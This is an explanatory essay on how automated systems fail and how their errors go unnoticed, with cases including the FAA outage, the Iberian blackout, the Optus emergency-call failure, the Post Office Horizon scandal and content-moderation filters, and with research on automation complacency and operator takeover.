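On 13 November 2026 a flood of connection attempts overloaded a communications network of the FAA, which runs air traffic control in the US. The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* puts the start of the problem at about 3:30 pm Eastern time and describes the nationwide halt to departures as a precaution. *Data Surge Linked to Nationwide FAA Outage* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the disruption affected 17 air traffic control centres.

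*Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026), a software engineer's review of that week's failures, gives the rate as 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds. That is 200 to 250 a second, which is low for a large website. Either each attempt took a lot of resources to process or the network had little spare capacity.

The leading explanation on 18 November was that a new router at El Dorado, Arkansas, had set off the flood. The FAA stopped installing new routers (Richardson, 2026, *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure*), which was prudent because the next installation might have had the same effect. The explanation has since changed. Officials first considered user error, an installation problem or a faulty router, according to EconoTimes' *FAA Network Instability Disrupts 17 Centers, Prompts Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). By December, AiSeek's *FAA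 ground stop on Nov. 13 disrupted about 18,000 flights* (2026), a second-hand summary, blamed two incompatible router models and a recent change from copper to fibre cable.

The failure may not have been metastable. If one router sent all the attempts, disconnecting it would have ended the flood. If other equipment also lost its connections and began retrying, staff would also have had to limit its retries before the network could recover.

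The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights that day but said the ground stop hadn't caused all of them. Richardson's figure is nearly 20,000, but the FAA's count seems safer to use.

Hochstein lists nine large failures in six days. Reportedly, none was an attack, but people dispute whether AI-driven patching caused some of them. At Workday, which runs payroll and personnel software for other companies, services at its disaster recovery site unexpectedly wrote to the live databases and left the data inconsistent.

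### Twenty-seven seconds in Spain

On 28 April 2025 a cascade of automatic disconnections cut off electricity across mainland Spain and Portugal. Each power plant disconnected to protect its own equipment from high voltage, which pushed the voltage higher for the plants that remained. The failure spread without any component having to take over another's work.

Power plants help control voltage by absorbing or supplying reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. When a plant that is absorbing reactive power disconnects, the voltage rises. The lines also carry less power afterwards, and lightly loaded lines raise the voltage further.

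An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, reconstructed the blackout in *Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025). In the half hour before the blackout, the grid's voltage and frequency twice began to swing back and forth. Operators calmed the swings by reducing exports to France and connecting more lines within Spain, but these steps also raised the voltage.

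At 12:32:57 a transformer in the Granada area disconnected several solar and wind plants. Larger groups of plants around Badajoz and elsewhere disconnected about 20 seconds later, bringing the total loss to more than 2,000 megawatts. Voltage then climbed steeply, and many more plants disconnected. As supply fell, automatic systems cut off some customers to reduce demand. Cutting demand is the right response to a power shortage, but it also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. By 12:33:24 both countries' grids had collapsed.

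Control-room staff could lower the voltage by connecting devices called shunt reactors, but in Spain they did this by hand, after working out what the grid needed. They might have used the earlier half hour differently, but they had no realistic chance of lowering the voltage in the last 27 seconds.

Investigators and companies disagreed about who should have prevented this. In its June 2025 report, the Spanish government criticised the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, for scheduling too few plants able to control voltage. It also criticised some power plants for controlling voltage less than the rules required, and found that some seemed to have disconnected before the voltage reached the permitted limit. Red Eléctrica defended its planning and blamed the power plants. In its final report in 2026, the ENTSO-E panel attributed the blackout to several interacting factors.

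### Whether such accidents are normal

Nobody could name a single cause, which probably would not have surprised the sociologist Charles Perrow. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that some systems will have serious accidents no matter how carefully people run them.

Perrow looked for two properties in a system, complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't immediately see. In a tightly coupled system, each step quickly leads to the next, with little slack. A university is complex, but a mistake there can usually wait a few days, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly easy to understand. When a system has both properties, small faults can combine and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called the resulting accidents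 "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, even if they are rare.

He also thought safety devices could make things worse, since each one adds new interactions. *Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software* (Hochstein, 2026) makes a similar point about computing. It lists the subsystems that engineers add for reliability as one source of unavoidable complexity, and it lists overload as one of the main problems behind major incidents.

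Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, challenged Perrow's pessimism. From the 1980s they studied organisations that seemed to run dangerous, complex operations with very few accidents, including US Navy aircraft carriers and the FAA's air traffic control. They called these high-reliability organisations. On a carrier's deck, several people watched the same landing, and even a junior sailor could call it off. Crews trained constantly, and when work became hectic, the highest-ranking person left decisions to whoever knew most about the problem.

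Those habits are evidence against one of Perrow's main arguments. He believed that complexity requires people on the spot to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central control, and that no organisation can provide both. The carriers appeared to switch between the two.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The weapons had never caused an accidental nuclear explosion, which seemed to support high reliability theory. But Sagan found that military organisations had played down a series of near-accidents, some of which involved the safety systems themselves. The lack of accidental explosions was therefore weak evidence of safety, as were NATS's years without a failure.

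For automated systems, which view is more useful depends largely on how much time people have to act. A sailor can wave off an aircraft because the approach lasts long enough for someone to see it going wrong. Spain's operators could not have intervened in 27 seconds, however well trained they were, so Perrow is more convincing about what happens once a fast cascade has begun. The Berkeley research is more useful for the months beforehand. An organisation that worried constantly about failure might have asked why Microsoft's load tests used weaker machines than the ones its customers depended on.

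Designers can also loosen the coupling between parts of a system. When the FAA's network failed, staff could stop departures because aircraft on the ground can wait. The delay was expensive, but it kept the communications problem from affecting more aircraft in the air.

### What to check before relying on failover

The most basic check is whether enough capacity remains after a failover at the busiest hour. If two data centres each run at 60 per cent of capacity, neither can take over the other's load, because it would then have to run at 120 per cent. With three sharing the load equally, each has to stay below about 67 per cent. The calculation should also subtract equipment that is out for maintenance and add any traffic that might arrive from other services, as Teams traffic did. Load tests should use the same kinds of machines as the live service.

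Retries need a limit that covers the whole system. If a request passes through three layers of software and each makes up to four attempts, one click can turn into 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, attempts at the bottom layer. Designers can let only one layer retry, or set a retry budget, which caps retries at, for instance, 10 per cent of new requests. In the invented service, this budget would hold the load to 8,800 attempts a second even if every request failed. All 100 servers together could handle that, but 86 could not. Programs should also wait longer after each failure, with some randomness in the wait, so that they don't all retry at the same moment. Limiting retries does mean that some requests will fail when another attempt would have succeeded.

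Partitions need testing under overload, because engineers can't tell from a diagram whether one will keep a failure from spreading. They can deliberately overload one partition and check whether its traffic, or some shared component, disturbs the others. If the partition contains the overload, its own users will lose service, even if servers elsewhere have room. That loss would be hard to justify for a single broken machine, so the software might redirect traffic when a few servers fail but stop redirecting when many fail together, which suggests a common cause.

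Finally, staff should rehearse starting the whole system from zero. Microsoft admitted that it hadn't designed its automated recovery for so broad a failure. Its engineers eventually applied the fix to large blocks of servers, sometimes more than half of a region at once. In the invented service, a cautious engineer who restarted ten servers first and opened them to everyone would send at least 8,000 requests a second to machines that could handle 1,000. The engineer would have to restart many more servers before admitting traffic, or let in only a small share of users.

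Power grids have the same difficulty. After a blackout, a few plants that can start without outside electricity supply small areas, and operators add customers and other plants at matching rates. If they add too many customers at once, the area can lose power again. Spain and Portugal could also draw on connections to neighbouring grids that still had power, but restoration took until after midnight in Portugal and about 4 am in Spain. Portugal had two plants ready to start without outside electricity. Both needed several attempts, and the second didn't succeed until almost five hours after the blackout.

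## Errors that only the person harmed can see

An automated system's error may be visible to only one person, unlike a blackout, which everyone affected notices. When software wrongly deletes a post or drops an emergency call, every screen in the control room can look normal. The error is then corrected only if the person harmed notices it, complains and is believed. Most people never complain, and those who do aren't typical, so an operator who judges a system by complaints can greatly overestimate its accuracy.

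### A filter that looks better than it is

Suppose people publish 100 million posts on an online platform, and 1 per cent of them break its rules. An automatic filter catches 95 per cent of the posts that break the rules, but it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 99 million. The platform removes every post the filter flags.

The filter removes 950,000 posts correctly and 990,000 wrongly. It classifies almost 99 per cent of all posts correctly, yet 51 per cent of its removals are false positives, meaning the posts were harmless. Harmless posts outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many mistakes. If only 0.1 per cent of posts broke the rules, about 91 per cent of removals would be wrong.

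Suppose that authors appeal 5 per cent of the wrongful removals and win every time. The platform then reverses 49,500 removals, or about 2.6 per cent of all removals. A manager who mistook that for the error rate would believe that 97 per cent of removals were right, when fewer than half were.

The share of appeals that succeed can mislead too, because it depends on how many rule-breakers appeal. The table assumes that all of their appeals fail.

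| Rightly removed authors who appeal | Total appeals | Appeals that succeed | Removals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49,500 | 100% | 2.6% |
| 5 per cent | 97,000 | 51% | 2.6% |
| 10 per cent | 144,500 | 34% | 2.6% |

The filter is the same in every row, but the success rate of appeals matches the filter's true error rate only in the middle row, where both groups appeal equally often.

### What European appeals show

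Users of online platforms in the EU appealed against 165 million moderation decisions in the first two years of the Digital Services Act, and the platforms reversed 30 per cent of them, according to the European Commission. The rate was higher in the second half of 2025, when the largest platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1 per cent of 45.3 million complaints, according to Maynard's tally of their reports in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but didn't report their outcomes.

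Reversal rates for individual services range from 9.6 per cent at YouTube to 93.5 per cent at the online shop SHEIN. This gap is not a reliable measure of how accurate their filters are. Sellers may appeal mainly when they can prove that a product is allowed, while video makers may appeal against almost anything. YouTube also suspended about 1.5 million users for making plainly unfounded complaints. Those complaints would lower its reversal rate without making its filter any better. Each platform also reviews its own decisions, so a low rate might come from reviewers who rarely admit a mistake.

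Users whose complaints are rejected can go to an independent dispute body, but few do. Maynard counted about one such case for every 3,000 complaints that platforms had decided. Platforms lost 85.5 per cent of the cases that ended in a decision, but this overstates how often they were found to have judged content wrongly, because some rulings go to the user by default. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) covers more than 10,200 rulings, 72 per cent of which were defaults in the user's favour because the platform hadn't supplied the disputed content. When the centre could examine the content, it overturned 59 per cent of the platforms' decisions.

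### YouTube's natural experiment

In spring 2020 the pandemic kept many of YouTube's human reviewers at home. The company could either remove only the videos that the remaining reviewers had time to check, or let its software remove more videos without review. It chose the second option and accepted lower accuracy, especially for violent extremism and child safety (YouTube, *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19*, 2020).

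Removals rose from 6.1 million in the first quarter to 11.4 million in the second, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*. Appeals rose from 165,941 to 325,439, as MyJoyOnline reported, and the share that succeeded rose from 25 to 50 per cent. These figures make it possible to compare the two quarters:

| | First quarter of 2020 | Second quarter of 2020 |
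|---|---|---|
| Removals that authors appealed | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Removals that YouTube reversed | 0.7% | 1.4% |

When people checked less of the software's work, uploaders were hardly more likely to appeal, but those who did were twice as likely to win. That is good evidence that the software made more mistakes, but it doesn't establish how many more. At least 1.4 per cent of the second quarter's removals were wrong, and if the appeals were typical of all removals, half were. YouTube had also stopped giving most uploaders a strike, a formal penalty, when software alone removed a video, so some with a good case may not have bothered to appeal.

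### Missed abuse and Meta's change of course

The filter in the example also leaves up 50,000 posts that break the rules, and these errors are often harder to discover than wrongful removals. Members of a closed group who enjoy a hateful post won't report it, and the victim of a scam may not recognise it until the money has gone. Appeals Centre Europe overturned platforms' decisions to leave content up (63 per cent of the cases it could review) more often than their decisions to remove it (52 per cent). For posts that users had reported as hate speech, it disagreed with the platform 70 per cent of the time.

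Platforms can usually reduce wrongful removals only by missing more harmful posts, and vice versa. Suppose the platform in the example makes its filter more cautious, so that it wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of harmless posts but catches 80 per cent of harmful ones instead of 95 per cent. Wrongful removals fall by 891,000, and missed posts rise by 150,000. The change is worthwhile unless a missed post does, on average, at least about six times as much harm as a wrongful removal. A missed crude insult probably doesn't do that much harm, but missed child abuse material or a scam that empties a pensioner's account surely does, so it makes sense to set the filter separately for each rule.

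In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, decided that it would generally wait for somebody to report a post before acting on less serious violations. It kept automatic scanning for serious ones such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that scanning for everything had caused "too many mistakes", according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025). He estimated that one or two in every ten removals might have been wrong. Meta also ended its US fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender. Critics suspected that it wanted to please the incoming Trump administration.

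In the first quarter of 2025, Meta removed 3.4 million posts for hateful conduct, down from 7.4 million a year earlier. That drop could mean fewer mistaken removals, more missed abuse or looser rules. To estimate missed abuse, Meta measures what it calls prevalence. According to Facebook (2019), staff label a sample of the content people have seen to estimate how much of it should not have been there.

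Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) found that prevalence had stayed steady for most kinds of violation. The exceptions include violent and graphic content on Facebook, which rose from about 0.15 to 0.20 per cent of views between late 2025 and mid-2026. Meta attributes the rise to events in the world. These results lend some support to Meta's decision, but Meta counts only violations of its current rules, so insults that it used to ban and now allows don't count as missed abuse. Prevalence is also an average over all views, so it doesn't show how much abuse reaches the people whom abusers single out. Someone can receive a hundred threats in an afternoon even when violations make up only one view in 500 across the platform.

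### Emergency calls that never connected

On 18 September 2025, emergency calls failed for about 14 hours on part of the network run by Optus, an Australian phone company. Its board asked Kerry Schott, a former director of the national broadband company, to review the failure. TelSoc's *CommsDay Story of the Week* describes her findings in detail.

Shortly after midnight, engineers at Optus's contractor Nokia locked a gateway before a firewall upgrade, although nobody had diverted its traffic. Ordinary calls failed briefly and then rerouted automatically. Calls to 000, the emergency number, had to register again each time, and many phones stopped trying or searched for a 3G network that no longer existed. Of the 605 people who tried to call, 150 got through by another route and 455 never got through.

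Two days later, Optus wrote in a draft statement, since released by Australia's Department of Infrastructure, that no alarm had alerted it to the failed calls. The review partly contradicts this. Alerts began within minutes of the work, but Nokia dismissed the first as a side effect of the upgrade. After a second alert, Optus asked whether the upgrade was responsible, but nobody investigated further. Schott blamed a lack of care. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025) calls this hindsight, since alerts during an upgrade are often ambiguous and the review didn't examine why the engineers' reading had seemed sensible to them. The objection is fair, because staff who are only told to take more care will face the same ambiguous alerts at the next upgrade.

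Optus's monitoring of emergency calls missed the outage because it tracked only national totals. Telstra, which answers 000 calls for all networks, saw nothing unusual either, according to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*. It answers about 32,000 calls a day, so the 455 missing callers amounted to 1.4 per cent of a normal day's calls. If the affected areas usually accounted for a tenth of all calls, the same 455 would have been 14 per cent of the local total, a drop that a regional count might well have revealed.

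From 10:13 am, five customers correctly told Optus's call centre that they couldn't reach 000. Staff followed a script, asking whether the caller was in immediate danger and then looking for a fault in the phone or the nearby network. One customer asked for advice on buying a new handset. The call centre hadn't heard of any outage, so it treated each report as a problem with one phone, and Optus remained unaware of the outage.

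Optus tested emergency calls only after South Australia's ambulance service contacted it at 1:31 pm. Nokia received the instruction to unlock the gateway at 2:20, and service returned within minutes. Nearly all of the response time had passed before Optus noticed the failure. Even then, Optus told Telstra that only about ten calls seemed to have failed. Newell's *Optus triple-0 failure* reports that Optus knew of about 100 affected callers after 8 pm and more than 600 by midnight. This delayed checks on whether those people were safe.

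Optus at first said four people had died after being unable to reach help. Newell's account of the review links the outage to two deaths. In July 2026 the telecoms regulator, ACMA (2026), took Optus to court, alleging it had breached two legal duties on 1,005 occasions. That number is higher than 605 presumably because some people tried to reach help more than once.

### When the operator blames the person who complains

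Optus's staff suspected that their customers' phones were at fault, whereas the UK Post Office suspected the people who ran its branches of dishonesty. From 1999 it installed Horizon, an accounting system from the company that became Fujitsu Services. Bugs in Horizon could make money appear to be missing from a branch, and the Post Office held the subpostmaster, the self-employed person in charge, liable for the shortfall. Helpline staff told many of the subpostmasters who rang that nobody else had the problem.

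Between 1999 and 2015 the Post Office prosecuted about 700 people, largely on Horizon's figures, for offences such as theft and false accounting. Some went to prison. The first report of the public inquiry, in 2025, concluded that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless somebody produced evidence that it wasn't, and the subpostmasters couldn't easily get the records that might have contained that evidence.

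After the Post Office introduced the Horizon computer system, hundreds of similar unexplained shortfalls appeared in subpostmasters' accounts. One such shortfall may well be theft, but hundreds needed another explanation. The Post Office kept treating them as separate cases, and it was the subpostmasters who eventually connected them. A group of 555 sued, and in 2019 the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon could have caused such shortfalls. In 2024 Parliament passed laws that quashed most of the remaining convictions.

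### Rights to a human review

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people some help in getting an automated decision changed. It restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan. An organisation may make these decisions only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person put their case to a human and contest the decision.

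An organisation can argue that this right doesn't apply because the computer didn't decide alone. The EU's highest court limited this argument in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, when it ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. But many smaller harms, such as the removal of a single post, probably aren't significant enough for Article 22 to apply.

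Article 20 of the Digital Services Act covers such errors on online platforms. Platforms, except small ones, must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision, and they may not settle them by automated means alone. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. The number of successful appeals suggests that this right is worth having, though appealing outside the platform can be slow. In December 2025, a Czech photographer complained to Appeals Centre Europe that Facebook had removed an artistic nude, which the photographer had blurred in line with the rules. Facebook restored it in March 2026. The centre's rulings aren't binding, and platforms don't consistently report whether they have followed them.

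Both rights also require the person harmed to start the process, and a successful complaint normally corrects only one decision, though the same fault may have affected thousands of people who did not complain. A human reviewer may also trust the computer, as the people who prosecuted the subpostmasters did.

### Checking decisions that nobody has contested

A random audit can find the errors that nobody reports. If the platform in the example checked 1,000 of its 1.94 million removals, it would find about 510 mistakes, and the true share would very probably be within three percentage points of 51 per cent. A small team could do this in a few days, and the result would correct the impression that 97 per cent of removals were right.

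Missed abuse takes more effort to find. Only about one in 2,000 of the posts that the filter leaves up breaks the rules, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain none about 60 per cent of the time. To find 50, reviewers would have to read nearly 100,000 posts. They can save work by sampling more heavily from posts that the filter almost removed, as long as they allow for this when they calculate the overall rate. Even if reviewers find no errors in 300 random decisions, the true error rate could still be as high as 1 per cent.

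Meta now publishes audits of this kind. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), staff relabel samples of removed content, sometimes with two reviewers and a third to settle disagreements. By mid-2026 they judged about 91 per cent of removals on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram to be correct. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 55 per cent of the Facebook removals that it could review. Both figures for Facebook may be accurate, because the centre saw only removals that somebody had disputed. Meta's error rate of about 9 per cent is the better estimate for Facebook removals overall, though Meta picks the samples, hires the reviewers and interprets its own rules. A regulator could test the figure by drawing its own sample.

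An overall average can hide a bad category or a bad week. According to Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025), the company measures accuracy separately for different types of violation because it removes hundreds of millions of Facebook spam items a quarter, but fewer than 10 million items for violence and incitement. In late 2025 a bug more than doubled wrongful removals for "a very brief period", according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). If the number doubled for three days, the quarter's total would rise by only about 3 per cent, so an organisation that wants to catch such faults has to sample daily.

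Even a daily audit is too slow for emergency calls, where the equivalent check is a test call. Before the Optus outage, Australia had planned to test its emergency call system every six months, which would almost certainly miss a failure lasting 14 hours. An automatic call through every gateway once an hour would have exposed the fault by about 1:30 am. The calls would need to go to a test line so they didn't occupy the people who answer real emergencies.

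Auditors also need evidence that doesn't come from the system they are checking. The Post Office's auditors counted the cash in its branches, compared it with Horizon's figure and, when the two differed, assumed Horizon was right. To test Horizon as well as the subpostmaster, they would have had to compare its entries with customers' receipts and the banks' records.

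## Whether the people called in can still take over

Optus restored emergency calls within minutes of learning of the failure, because engineers only had to unlock a gateway. Many takeovers are harder, because the person called in may have to work out what a plant is doing, decide what to change and control it by hand after the automation has done all of this for months. That person will have had less practice if the automation is more reliable.

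### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account of this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about process plants. Designers often automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, but they leave the operators every task they couldn't work out how to automate. In practice, operators watch the automation and take over when it fails.

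Experiments have shown that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens. A plant therefore needs automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. If a plant uses a computer because it decides faster and considers more factors than operators can, they also can't check its decisions as it makes them.

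Automation can also hide a fault as it develops. If the tank from the first section sprang a leak, the controller would partly close the outlet valve, so the level would fall less than it otherwise would. An operator who watched only the level might not notice the leak until the valve was fully closed and the controller could do no more.

To take over, an operator needs skill, knowledge of how the plant behaves and an up-to-date picture of what it is doing. Skilled operators bring a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while beginners overshoot and have to correct. Skills fade without use, so Bainbridge warned that an experienced operator who has only monitored for years may now be inexperienced. The up-to-date picture also takes time to build. Operators who ran plants by hand came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. If a tank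 will overflow in ten minutes, an operator who needs 15 to understand the situation will be too late.

As automation becomes more reliable, operators get less practice at taking over. If a plant needs a manual takeover once every two years and five crews share the shifts, each crew will face one about every ten years. If engineers make failures five times rarer, the interval grows to about 50 years, which is longer than a career. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators wouldn't have those skills.

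### Missed faults and slow recoveries

Automation complacency is people's tendency to check a system less when it is usually right. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. They had 40 people fly a simple simulated aircraft on a PC in four half-hour sessions. In the main experiment, participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while the computer monitored the gauges and corrected faults. Participants also had to catch any fault the computer missed.

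*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment of this design with 24 people. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. For half the participants, the computer caught the same number each time, either 14 or nine. For the other half, it switched between 14 and nine every ten minutes. People whose computer varied in reliability were soon catching more than 80 per cent of the faults it missed. Those whose computer was constant caught far fewer, about a third in the 1993 results.

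Whether the computer with constant reliability caught 14 faults or nine made no significant difference, so people seem to have relaxed because it was predictable rather than because it was good at catching faults. They were also flying the aircraft. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people caught faults very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task. An operator who has paperwork to finish between alarms is more like the participants who had to do both. Real equipment is much more reliable than the computer in these experiments, and faults may be months apart, so complacency at work could well be worse.

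People can also be slow to recover after they notice a failure. In 1995, Endsley and Kiris had people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes or recommends decisions from stored rules. When the system failed, people who had lost track of the situation took longer to decide what to do. How much control people had kept before the failure made a large difference. The researchers thought the most likely reason was that following a program's decisions is more passive than making one's own.

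More automation improves performance while it works and worsens performance when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Their evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which ranked the versions of each system from less to more automated and correlated that order with people's performance. The average correlation was 0.51 in normal operation and −0.34 after the automation failed. A correlation of 1 would mean that performance always rose with automation, and −1 that it always fell.

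The losses seemed largest when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the experiments that included this change, the correlation after a failure was −0.90, but that figure appears to rest on only two experiments. Only nine of the 18 experiments measured performance after a failure, and most of the participants were students.

### What airline pilots forget

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft. Without the autopilot they made somewhat more errors in speed and height, but they had mostly kept their ability to read the instruments and handle the controls, even though they rarely practised.

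The pilots' thinking skills had suffered more. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, seven of the 16 misjudged the point where they should have abandoned the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one completed the flight without a significant navigation error. The researchers also secretly disabled the system that normally warns of instrument faults, then introduced three faults.

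| Fault | Noticed something wrong | Checked other instruments | Left the assigned path or neared a stall | Found the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Heading was off | 15 of 16 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many still followed the faulty instrument. In the airspeed test, half the pilots set off the stall warning between 4 and 13 times before they regained control.

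Pilots whose minds wandered more during the flight made more navigation errors and had more trouble with the airspeed fault. Casner and colleagues suggest that people may keep their thinking skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing. That is plausible, but the study can't establish it, because it had no comparison group of pilots who had always flown by hand, and some people may be less attentive in any cockpit.

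### Air France 447

An airspeed fault like the one in the simulator occurred on 1 June 2009 on Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. According to the final report of the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected, and two co-pilots had to fly by hand at night and at high altitude while the captain was resting.

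The probes cleared within about a minute, and holding the usual pitch and engine power would have kept the plane flying safely until then. Instead, the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The plane climbed about 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but the crew never recognised the stall. The plane hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

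The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped because the measured speed was so low that the computers rejected the data behind the warning. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the speed reading rose and the warning came back.

The crew noticed at once that the autopilot had disconnected, so complacency doesn't explain this accident well. They lacked practice and didn't understand what the plane was doing. The BEA found that neither co-pilot had trained in manual handling or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude.

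### Too many alarms, or none

Alarms, which are supposed to make up for people's poor attention, overwhelmed the operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, after a lightning storm disturbed the plant on 24 July 1994. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that a valve meant to let liquid out of a vessel was shut, although the control system showed it as open. The operators kept pumping liquid in for hours. About 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons eventually escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people and causing about £48 million in damage.

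In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. The plant had about 2,040 different alarms, and its engineers had given 87 per cent of them high priority, so the ranking hardly helped the operators choose which to deal with first. But the number of alarms doesn't explain what happened in the earlier hours, when the operators had more time. The investigators also criticised the control screens, which gave no overview of the whole process. An overview might have led someone to compare the flow in with the flow out.

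At 2:14 pm on 14 August 2003, the alarm software stalled at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, and the operators' screens gave no sign of it. According to the official US-Canadian investigation, the main server failed at 2:41. The backup server took over with the alarm program still stalled, and failed 13 minutes later. Computer staff restarted the system but didn't check with the operators that the alarms were working.

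Three major power lines sagged into trees and disconnected between 3:05 and 3:41. Other organisations phoned to report trouble, but the operators had seen no alarms and doubted the reports. The operators began to realise what was happening at about 3:42. At 4:06 another line disconnected and a cascade began that blacked out areas with about 50 million people within minutes.

The investigators concluded that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:06 could have prevented the cascade. The operators did not know they had a problem until 88 minutes after the alarm failure, which left them 24 minutes to understand the state of the grid and decide to black out many of their own customers.

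Twenty years earlier, Bainbridge had asked who would notice when an alarm system failed. One answer is a separate program that sends a harmless test signal through the alarm system every minute and sounds a bell if nothing comes out. The program would have to run on different equipment, or the same fault could disable both.

### The case for trusting the automation

People wouldn't necessarily do better without the automation. In the flight simulation, a computer that caught 14 of 16 faults and an inattentive person who caught a third of the rest would together deal with 14.7 faults. A computer that caught nine and an alert person who caught 80 per cent of the rest would deal with 14.6. The better computer makes up for the person's inattention as long as every missed fault does about the same harm, which isn't the case if one of them can destroy the plant.

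People can also do harm by intervening. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the emergency cooling system started automatically, as it should have. The operators mistakenly thought the reactor held too much water and cut the flow, which helped cause the partial meltdown. A drill that rewards people only for taking over could make such mistakes more likely.

Some researchers doubt that the lumberjack effect applies to skilled professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning's *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) reanalyses four studies in nuclear plant simulators. In one, automation brought a reactor from a cold start to half power while operators helped when something failed. The researchers found 17 probable cases of operators losing touch with the plant, but experts who examined these cases did not find the expected losses in performance. *The Absence of Degree of Automation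 Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), by the same researchers, covers another of the four studies, in which licensed crews followed operating procedures with different amounts of computer help. More automation didn't make the crews worse at handling failures, and their awareness of the situation improved.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the study wasn't a proper test because the automation never failed. The fault was in a plant valve, and the computer was still available to help the crew deal with it. They also pointed out that the study had only eight crews in each condition, and that operators reported more of the expected difficulties when automation was high. The first objection seems decisive for this experiment, but the results still give some reason to think that automation can help a skilled crew through an emergency if it keeps working.

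Other evidence from realistic settings is mixed. Balfe, in *Impact of Automation*, tested expert operators in a complex simulation and confirmed some of the laboratory results. Studies of partly automated cars, which steer and keep their distance while the driver supervises, have conflicting findings. Vasta and Biondi (2025) report in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that some studies found drivers looked away from the road much more, some found their mental workload was poorly suited to the task, and others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

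Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, object to treating people as unreliable machine parts. Designers can't foresee every situation, and systems work largely because people adapt to the ones nobody planned for. For example, anaesthetic teams in one hospital study had to rearrange a new monitor's display before each heart operation to follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Hollnagel and Dekker call this human variability an indispensable asset. They don't measure how often improvising helps or harms, and the crew of Air France 447 also departed from procedure. People also need knowledge of a system to improvise well, and nobody had told the 737 MAX pilots about the software they were trying to counteract.

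### Keeping people ready

**Regular manual running** is the simplest remedy. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly in each shift. Another experiment in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* offers some support. People switched between manual and automatic control every ten minutes and performed no worse when they returned to manual, but each group had only six people, and ten minutes is too short for skills to fade. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, which simulates an operator's learning on a computer, also treats it as well established that handing back control from time to time helps.

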